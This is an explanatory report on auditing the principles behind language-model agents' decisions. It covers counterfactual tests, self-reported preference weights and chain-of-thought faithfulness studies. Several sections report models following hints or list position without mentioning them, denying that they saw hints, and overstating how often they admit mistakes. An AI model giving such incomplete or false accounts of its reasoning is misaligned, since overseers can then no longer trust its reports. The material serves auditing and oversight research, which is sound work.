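# Can language-model agents audit the principles behind their own decisions?

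## What it means to identify the principle behind a decision

Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model to choose actions, such as searching a website or placing an order, and then carry them out. Because the model produces text, anyone can ask an agent why it chose as it did, and it will nearly always give a fluent answer, but that answer may not be true. Some researchers think that agents can report the rules they decide by. Others think these reports are reconstructed after the fact, and a third group prefers to set the rules in advance and check that agents follow them. All three groups need a way to find out which rule an agent actually followed.

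*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. A decision therefore depends on the model, prompt and harness together, and a finding about one combination may not hold for another.

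A *decision principle* is a rule, heuristic or weighting that selects one option over others across many cases. "Buy the cheapest" is one, and so is "take whatever comes first", even if nobody wrote it down and the agent never mentions it. The term describes a regularity in the agent's choices and does not imply that the model contains a matching sentence. A *driving cause* is an input feature or principle that, if changed, would have changed the decision. A *self-report* is the agent's account of why it made a decision.

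*Self-monitoring* means tracking one's own decision process while it runs. A *principle audit* happens after or between decisions, and examines which principle drove them and whether it was the right one. The agent or someone else can do the audit. An agent in a ReAct loop (reason, act, read the result, repeat) writes notes between actions. These notes may contain self-reports, but writing them is not an audit.

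### Three questions about one purchase

In an invented example, an office manager sends requests for supplies to a purchasing agent. For each request, the agent receives a list of four offers and buys one. When the manager asks what rule it follows, it replies that it picks the cheapest offer. On Tuesday it buys a box of paper for $31.

People who ask why an agent did something tend to combine three questions: what it did, which principle it used to choose, and whether that principle was the right one. We can answer the first from the transaction log, which records the offers, the tool call and the payment. We can't answer the second from the log, because the $31 box was both the cheapest and the first on the list, so the agent could have chosen it for either reason. The third depends on what the manager wanted. If she needed the paper by Wednesday and the cheap box takes a week to arrive,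 the agent bought the wrong box even if it followed its stated rule perfectly.

The answers can easily differ. An agent that always takes the first offer will seem to be looking for the lowest price as long as the supplier lists the cheapest offers first, and a manager who checks only what it paid will notice nothing until the supplier changes the sorting. An agent can also describe its rule accurately and still have a bad rule. Judging whether the rule is right requires a standard from outside the agent, such as the manager's instructions or the company's purchasing policy.

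*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of an agent in a simple grid world, similarly argues that outputs alone cannot show why an agent fails, since different faults can produce similar behaviour and call for different repairs. Better page parsing will help if the purchasing agent overpays because it misread a price, but not if it overpays because it favours the top of the list.

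### The counterfactual test

A *counterfactual test* changes one feature of the input, reruns the agent and checks whether its decision changes. Suppose an auditor takes 200 of the purchasing agent's past requests and runs each one twice. In one run the cheapest offer stands first in the list. In the other it has traded places with the last offer, and every price, rating and delivery date stays as it was. The agent buys the cheapest offer in 184 of the 200 runs (92%) when that offer comes first, and in 116 (58%) when the same offer comes last. These numbers are invented, like the agent. The effect of position is the difference between the two rates:

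$$P(\text{buys cheapest} \mid \text{first}) - P(\text{buys cheapest} \mid \text{last}) = 0.92 - 0.58 = 0.34$$

If position made no difference, the two rates would differ only by chance, and with 200 requests the standard error on the gap is only about 4 points. So list position also affects the choice, and the self-report leaves it out.

The self-report still has some value. An agent that picked at random would choose the cheapest of four offers 25% of the time, and this one chooses it 58% of the time even when it is listed last. "I pick the cheapest" seems to describe a real tendency but not all of its causes. The role of price also needs testing, because the agent might be responding to something that goes along with low prices, such as a familiar brand. To check, the auditor would swap the prices of two offers and keep the order the same.

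A single rerun proves little about what decided a purchase, because agents usually sample their outputs with some randomness and can buy different things from the same list. In the invented case, there must be at least 68 requests for which the agent bought the cheapest offer when it was at the top of the list and something else when it was at the bottom. But the auditor cannot tell whether position decided any particular one of those purchases unless she runs the same request many times in each order.

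It can also be hard to change only one thing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested shopping models by raising the price of one of two matched products step by step and recording when the model switched to the other. They acknowledge that a model may treat a higher price as a sign of quality. Such a test can show that price affects the model's choice without showing how the model interpreted it.

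Real agents do show position effects like the one in the invented example. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, randomly shuffling the products' positions and varying prices, ratings and promotional tags. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. Among the columns, GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. In a separate test where one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

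Those models are from 2025, and their particular biases may not have lasted. When Gemini 2.5 Flash went from its preview version to its official release, its preference moved from the bottom row to the top, so an audit of the preview would have given the wrong answer about its successor.

### Why one decision rarely identifies a principle

The $31 box was the cheapest offer and the first in the list. Suppose it also had the best rating and the fastest delivery. Then at least four simple rules predict Tuesday's purchase, and the purchase gives no reason to prefer any of them. The strength of the evidence for one rule over another is the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the observed choice. When both rules make the choice nearly certain, that ratio is close to 1, and even a thousand more purchases of the same kind would not help the auditor decide between them.

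What she needs is a request on which the rules disagree. Here is an invented one:

| Place in list | Price | Rating | Delivery | Rule that selects this offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 | 4.2 | 5 days | Take the first offer |
| 2 | $31 | 4.1 | 6 days | Take the cheapest |
| 3 | $42 | 4.8 | 4 days | Take the best rated |
| 4 | $39 | 4.4 | 1 day | Take the fastest |

An auditor learns more from one purchase from this list than from a month of purchases from lists like Tuesday's. But one purchase is still not enough to identify the principle, because an agent may weigh several features against one another, and some weighting of price against delivery time will select the second offer just as "take the cheapest" does. To distinguish a weighting from a simple rule, the auditor needs many cases with different trade-offs.

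Psychologists who study human choice have the same problem. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between pairs of options that varied on nine attributes. Their simulations indicated that they needed that many choices to measure one person's weights and method accurately. They also fitted several kinds of rule. The textbook rule multiplies each attribute by a graded weight and adds up the results. Common shortcuts include deciding on a single attribute and giving equal weight to every attribute one cares about. The textbook rule was the best fit for only 40% of participants, so assuming it for everyone would have misdescribed the majority.

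Averages can also hide a principle. In an experiment by Buecheler and colleagues, one of two matched products carried a sales cue, such as a claim to be a best-seller, and that product came first in exactly half of the trials. A model that is indifferent to the cue and a model that always takes the first option would both choose that product 50% of the time overall. Only splitting the trials by position distinguishes them. The indifferent model chooses the product 50% of the time in either position, while the other chooses it 100% of the time when it comes first and 0% when it comes second.

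High choice rates can also mislead, because they can hide differences in how strongly cues affect a decision. When two products cost the same, the one with the cue was chosen at least 95% of the time in each of six cue conditions. Differences between the cues appeared only when the researchers raised the price of the product with the cue. The premium at which its share fell to one half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

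### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the actual cause of a decision, and *plausible* if it sounds like a good reason for it. When an agent buys the cheapest offer, "It was the cheapest" is almost always plausible, even if something else caused the purchase. "It was at the top of the list" would sometimes be the faithful explanation, even though it sounds absurd.

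Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often misreport the causes of their judgements because they infer a plausible cause rather than remember how they made the judgement. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

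Such reports can still be right. In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants then said how much each fact had affected their ratings of her. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. Observers who saw only a short description of each fact, not the file, reached 0.98 on intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

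They acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, thought that the review of earlier research was selective and that the data did not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what answer the researcher expects. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On that view, a shopper might know perfectly well how she compared the stockings without knowing what biased the comparison. This may be an adequate defence of introspection, but an auditor still needs to know what biased the comparison.

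Morris and colleagues report considerably more favourable results. Their participants chose between rental homes or films and then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. The average correlation between participants' reported weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate when reporting how they had made their choices. Between 35% and 47% identified the full combination of shortcuts they had or had not used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

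Participants also did better than observers who saw all the participants' choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. The gap in average correlation was 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Morris and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, but acknowledge that people might instead draw on private knowledge of their own habits.

The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. The rental study showed participants every attribute in a table, and each was a respectable reason for choosing a home. The researchers randomised the order of the options and asked about attributes and methods, so the study did not test whether people notice when an option's position influences them. People may be good at reporting how they weighed what they recognise as reasons, but bad at reporting influences that nobody would offer as a reason. An audit that checks only the weights an agent claims to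 use could therefore pass an agent with a large position bias. Language models can also report better behaviour than they show. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models selected explicit admission of mistakes as their typical behaviour in 96.4% of responses, but the observed frequency was 22.9%.

### Monitoring and control

Knowing what drives a decision and changing it are different abilities. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide a cognitive system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how the task is going. Information flows up to the meta-level in *monitoring* and down to the object level in *control*, which starts, continues or stops something there. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

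Monitoring can steer behaviour even when it is inaccurate. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told people to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, but the participants later recalled only 49% of the items. For this reason, Nelson and Narens treat introspective reports as data to explain. They propose to examine introspection the way someone who studies optics examines a telescope, for its distortions as well as for what it shows correctly.

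In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) apply the scheme to generative AI without making any claim about consciousness. They count monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. Nelson and Narens describe a case that falls short of this, a "spylike mechanism" that has information about a system but no power over it. A purchasing agent would be in the same situation if it correctly reported its position bias but kept buying from the top of the list. Allouah and colleagues explicitly told their shopping agents to ignore position, but the instruction did not significantly reduce the effect of position.

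## The view that agents can report the principles they decide by

If agents could accurately report why they chose as they did, a principle audit could start by asking them and take very little effort. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed experimental support for this view. They note that people mostly learn about each other's motives by asking, and suggest that researchers could treat a model's answers as hypotheses to investigate. They also hope that training could make such answers more accurate in general. If training on decisions that researchers can check also improved reports about decisions they can't check, the reports they can't check would deserve more trust.

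Their work builds on *Tell me about yourself*, a paper that Jan Betley and colleagues published in January 2025. Betley's team trained existing models further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning, to give them broad tendencies such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could then describe these tendencies with significant accuracy, without any hint in the prompt. The training examples showed risky or cautious behaviour but never described the model as risky or cautious, so the models could not simply repeat a description from those examples.

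However, "I take risks" is a vague principle. To predict a particular decision, an auditor needs to know something like how much extra return would make a risk worth taking. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked whether models could report their preferences as numbers.

### Teaching preferences without stating them

They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and invented 100 tasks in which a fictional or legendary character has to choose between two options. Macbeth always chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's options differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For every character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The character then chooses whichever option $o$ has the higher weighted sum:

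$$\max_{o \in \{a,b\}} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. A negative weight means the character prefers less of that attribute.

Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of +90 (the numbers are invented). Condo A exceeds condo B by half of the possible range in floor area and by four tenths of the possible range in natural light, and the two are otherwise the same. The extra space lowers A's score by 30 points and the extra light raises it by 36, so Macbeth picks A. If A's advantage in light were only three tenths of the range, it would add 27 points and he would pick B.

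The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in total. Each example showed two options and which one the character picked, but never the weights. They then asked each trained model to make 50 new choices on behalf of each character, each in a separate context (the text a model processes when it answers).

To collect the reports, the researchers showed the model ten further pairs of options per character, again in separate contexts, and asked it to state how heavily it was weighting each attribute without stating its decision. They then averaged the ten answers. Because the model never chose and reported in the same context, it couldn't infer its preferences from its choices, as an outside observer might.

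### How choices reveal weights

The researchers knew which weights they had drawn for Macbeth, but they did not know which weights a model used when it chose for him, because the training might have worked imperfectly. They estimated these with *logistic regression*, a standard method for relating a choice between two options to the differences between them. Apart from a constant, the model's log odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are

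$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_5 d_5, \qquad d_i = \frac{a_i - b_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the options on attribute $i$ as a fraction of that attribute's range. The regression looks for the values of $\beta$ that best account for all the choices together, and these are the estimated weights.

The condo example shows why this works. A model that picks A when A's advantage in light is 0.4, but B when it is 0.3, must weight light between 1.25 and 1.67 times as heavily as floor area. The true ratio is 1.5. Each further choice with a different trade-off can narrow the range. Choices reveal only the sign and relative size of the weights, since doubling all of Macbeth's weights would leave his choices the same.

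### How accurate the reports were

All the figures below are correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights drawn for the characters and weights the trained model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights an untrained model reported and weights the trained model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights the trained model reported and weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
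| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that the models learned the preferences well. The third row shows that they could also report these preferences without being trained to. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The reports would give an auditor a rough idea of how much each attribute affects the model's decisions, but they would often be wrong about a particular attribute.

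Common-sense guessing can't explain the trained models' results. A model might guess that Macbeth likes high ceilings because most people do, but the weights were random, so Macbeth was just as likely to prefer low ones. Guessing could still have partly worked if the training had only partly replaced a model's original preferences, because the weights it used would then still reflect some common sense. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by giving the same questions to the untrained models, which had the same common sense but had never seen the characters' choices. Their answers had almost no relationship to the weights that the trained models used. The higher of the two correlations was 0.10, which accounts for only 1% of the variation.

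The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, and repeated this with the two halves swapped. The correlations rose to about 0.75. The researchers also had the models choose on behalf of 100 new characters whose preferences they had never learned, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. Here the models relied on their native preferences, meaning whatever they already assumed such a character would like. Training on accurate reports about the original characters improved reports about these preferences too.

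This is the most encouraging result for an auditor, because real agents' preferences don't come from a researcher's random numbers. But some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer the question. The prompt has the model rate how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without explaining that a negative number means that less is better. A model that strongly prefers low prices might answer +90 instead of −90. Examples of correct reports would fix this misunderstanding without teaching the model anything about its preferences. If that happened, the models had more self-knowledge before the training than their scores suggest, and the training added less.

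The check against guessing also doesn't cover native preferences. A model that uses common sense to choose Valjean's cereal can use the same common sense to describe the choice. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) suggests this explanation for a similar result in its experiments, where all but the smallest model reported their preferences better than chance before any training. So the initial correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 are weak evidence of self-knowledge. The increase to about 0.70 is better evidence, because examples with random weights could hardly have taught the models what people usually like.

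### Comparisons with people

The trained models' correlations of about 0.75 fall within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing films and rental homes. The comparison is loose because Morris and colleagues averaged one correlation per person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice.

*Worth the Weight* compares language models with people more directly by giving models and 436 people the same task. They chose between homes that varied on six attributes, then reported in two formats how much weight they had placed on each. In the first study, GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. In the second, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as people or better. The paper concludes that language models gained accurate knowledge of their own decision weights relatively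 recently.

This is encouraging for auditing agents by asking them, but homes are a familiar subject. Models have read a lot about what buyers value, so one with conventional preferences can describe them without examining itself. A person with unusual tastes could not describe them from general knowledge alone. The study is therefore stronger evidence that newer models' reports are accurate in this setting than it is of how the models produce them.

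### A replication on open models

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with random weights on Qwen3, a family of openly available models, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9 between the weights drawn and the weights used. Only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers have no firm explanation for this, but it means an auditor would do better to ignore those reports than to trust them.

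In the largest model, accurate reporting also developed later than choosing. After 1,000 training steps of one run, the correlation for choices was already 0.82, but the correlation between reported and used weights was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports. These figures come from the best of 15 randomly selected training configurations, which the researchers chose partly for its accurate reports, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical training run would produce.

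Atkinson and colleagues also trained two sizes of Gemma-4, a newer model family from Google. The model both chose well and reported accurately only in some runs of the larger version, which has 31 billion parameters. In the other runs where the model learned to choose well, the correlation for reports was 0.3 or less. Accuracy in reports either rose along with accuracy in choices or stayed low, so the delay did not recur. In both families, good performance on a task did not guarantee accurate reports about it, even across copies of the same model.

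Letting a model reason before it answers may also make its reports more accurate. The main Qwen3 tests required an immediate answer. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason first, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, even during the period when its immediate answers were poor. They evaluated only one training run this way, but most current agents reason before they act, so the low scores for immediate answers may understate how accurately those agents can report their principles.

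Because the models were open, the researchers could also look for the source of the reports. A language model processes text through a series of layers. The researchers switched off parts of what the model had learned and found that the accurate version of Qwen3 stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate version. They suspect that whatever the model uses to put information into words can only draw on preferences stored early enough.

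They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. Training only later layers never produced comparable results. This is stronger evidence than the difference between the two versions of the larger model, because the researchers changed where the model could store its preferences and the reports changed with it.

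In a final experiment, the researchers compared 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to its choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. The two groups overlap, so the score can't certify an individual model as an accurate reporter. The researchers note that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer for unrelated reasons.

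### What the models may be reporting from

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would might also teach it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. It could then repeat that description without using the process that makes the choice. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agree that it leaves this possibility open. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) classes the study with work on whether models can describe their patterns of output, not their internal mechanisms.

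The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found makes a completely separate description less likely, at least for their accurate models as a group. But a model could use the same stored preferences to choose and to report without observing itself choosing.

If the purchasing agent says that it weights price twice as heavily as delivery time, and its purchases confirm this, the manager can use the answer wherever it came from. The source matters once the agent's behaviour changes. If the manager adds an instruction to prefer fast delivery, an agent that consults its current decision process should report a new weighting, while one that repeats a stored description may still give the old one. The experiments with random weights didn't test this, because the preferences stayed fixed between the choices and the reports.

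Training on accurate reports could run into the same problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes fine-tuning four models on records of their own measured behaviour. Because this training can change a model, one round teaches the model about its earlier behaviour. The gains were also narrow. Training models on how often they behaved in some way under given conditions improved their reports of such rates, but not their predictions about specific items. Training on single prompts helped them predict their responses to single prompts, but not their general tendencies. Plunkett and colleagues found that their training carried over from instilled to native preferences, but in both tests the models reported the same five numbers about the same kind of choice.

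### From average weights to a single decision

A manager who asks about the $31 box of paper wants to know what decided that purchase, which may not be the factor the agent weights most heavily. Suppose the agent's weight on low price is 80 and its weight on fast delivery is 40. If two offers differ in price by a tenth of its range and in delivery time by six tenths of its range, price contributes 8 points and delivery contributes 24, so delivery decides the purchase even though price has twice the weight.

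If the agent adds up weighted attributes, accurate weights are enough to work this out for any purchase. But the experiments with random weights test only whether a model can accurately report its average weights. Singh and colleagues likewise say that the design measures stable traits, not the computation behind one response.

Freedman and Toni (2026) studied single decisions in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave models pairs of drugs, policies or software products with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. The models had to choose one option and name the attribute that mattered most. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. For each model and type of option, they fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems, then used it to predict the model's choice and the attribute behind it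 on 100 new problems.

The regression predicted the model's choice correctly 80.4% of the time. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute the model named matched the one the regression identified. This match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it. Extended reasoning improved the match in all three subjects for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen3. It worsened in all three for Ministral, but the researchers had to switch to a separately trained version of that model.

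The 61% figure probably understates the models' accuracy. Freedman and Toni identified the most important attribute from the option that the regression predicted, but the model chose the other option in about a fifth of cases. If models name only attributes that favour the option they chose, none of these cases can count as a match, because an attribute can't favour both options. The match rate among the remaining cases is then about 76% (61.0 divided by 80.4).

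Many of the remaining mismatches were close calls, where the top two attributes mattered almost equally and naming the second would hardly be a false account. In a separate analysis based on the options the models chose, Freedman and Toni ranked decisions by how far the most important attribute was ahead of the second. The model named a different attribute from the one identified by the regression in 42.0% of cases in the closest quarter, but in only 11.0% in the clearest quarter.

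Still, some of the reports seem to be wrong. In 314 cases where the model and the regression disagreed, the researchers ran a counterfactual test by removing one attribute from the options and repeating the choice. Removing the attribute that the regression had identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute that the model had named. So when the two disagree, an auditor should usually rely on the regression, although the attribute the model names often matters too.

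### Rules that are not weights

All of these experiments favour principles expressed as weights or as a most important attribute. Psychologists have described other ways to choose, and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) defines two of the best known. An agent using *take the best* considers attributes in order of how reliably they indicate the better option, and decides on the first one where the options differ. An agent using *tallying* counts how many attributes favour each option and ignores the size of the differences.

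Suppose the purchasing agent follows the take-the-best rule and compares prices first. It will buy a box that is one cent cheaper even if the box takes a month longer to arrive. No set of ordinary weights behaves this way in every case, because a large enough difference in delivery time would outweigh one cent. A regression would still produce weights, with a large one on price, and the agent could report similar numbers. The report would then agree with the regression, but neither would describe the rule the agent follows.

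Freedman and Toni compared their regression with simpler rules. One that chose the option with more winning attributes, which is a form of tallying, was 17% less accurate at predicting choices, and one that gave every attribute equal weight was 11% less accurate. But they did not ask models whether they were following such a rule. Researchers could use Plunkett and colleagues' training method to test whether a model can report the form of its principle as well as the numbers in it. They would generate the training choices with take the best for some characters and with a weighted sum for others, and then ask the model how each character decides.

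### Causes that the questions leave out

The tests also give the model the attributes to consider, so they can't reveal an influence missing from the question, such as list position.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared how often models mentioned each attribute when explaining their hotel choices in their own words with how much that attribute affected the choices. Across 35,223 reasons, the rank correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 depending on the model. But list position appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons, although it accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on choices. The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which accounted for 9.4%. Brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence but appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons.

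Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash described their preferences for homes at least as accurately as people did. Both are also among the models that showed a position bias in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop.

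## The view that the reports are reconstructions after the fact

The view that self-reports are reconstructions can explain why a model may describe its preferences accurately but never mention its position bias. Language models are trained on many texts in which people give reasons for what they did. A model trained on thousands of buyers' explanations can infer which reason usually goes with a given choice, and give that reason without using any information about what caused its own choice. Its report will be accurate if the choice had the usual causes and inaccurate otherwise. People rarely say they bought an item because it was at the top of the list, so a model that reconstructs its reasons will rarely say so either.

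*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers such as 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table, which supplies a rough answer for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying. That is how people explain addition, but it leaves out part of what the model did.

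### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

In an influential early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and had the models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter, such as B. The models then often chose B for the new question too. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

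Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to think at length before they answer, but these models' explanations can still be incomplete. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to exam questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the reasoning that omitted hints tended to be longer than the reasoning that acknowledged them, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

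Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. For example, one hint is that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and another is that the model chose that answer in an earlier conversation. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

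DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new definition of acknowledgement was broader. When a second method classified the same responses, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the hints and on how responses are classified, and none of them is a general rate at which models disclose their influences.

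They also leave out the influence that most resembles the purchasing agent's bias. Young's sixth hint moved the target answer to the top of the list. It changed few answers, and the main results exclude it because it adds no text for a model to acknowledge.

Agents receive much of their information from tools, and this seems to make omissions more common. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as the user's political views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. Across 5,000 test cases, they measured how often the answer followed the preference and, when it did, how often the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. All 15 models recorded this decision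 less often when the evidence came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including newer proprietary ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All eleven followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so an auditor can't easily look up how a particular model performs.

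### Omitting a cause and being unable to report it

These experiments measure what models mention without being asked. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning might still name it if an auditor asked about it directly.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. But when they replaced these explanations with an ellipsis, the models changed their answers in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases the written reasoning had helped to produce the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint.

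Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or in marks beside an answer, extra samples made little difference.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

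$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A manager who reads a single explanation would usually miss the hint. An auditor could still use this result by asking for many explanations, collecting every cause they mention, and running a counterfactual test on each cause.

Young found another sign that models leave out information they have already written down. Using a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss influences mentioned in the reasoning.

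It is harder to show that models can identify an influence when asked. Gema and colleagues showed 11 of their 15 models the evidence about the user on its own, and each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. So the models understood the evidence, but they could do so without knowing that it had changed their answers. The researchers also told all 15 models to name the source of any relevant information and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed preferences in user messages without recording the decision. However, the researchers looked for these statements only in the reasoning, so they would have missed any in the final answers.

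Models may also deny an influence outright. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models used a hint in a question to answer it but wrote that they saw no hints.

### Asking a model what would change its decision

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had a model make a prediction from a few facts, then asked it to change those facts so that it would have made the opposite prediction. For example, a model that predicts that a patient is at high risk of heart disease might reply that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. The model is predicting the result of a counterfactual test on itself, and researchers can check the prediction by giving the model the changed facts.

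The reply is *valid* if the model switches when it is given the changed facts in a new context, without its earlier prediction. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would have made the model switch. In a blog post about the paper, Mayne supposes that the model switches at a blood pressure of 110. A reply of 80 is valid but not minimal, and gives the doctor a poor idea of the model's threshold. A reply of 120 would be invalid, and a doctor who relied on it might prescribe treatment that leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

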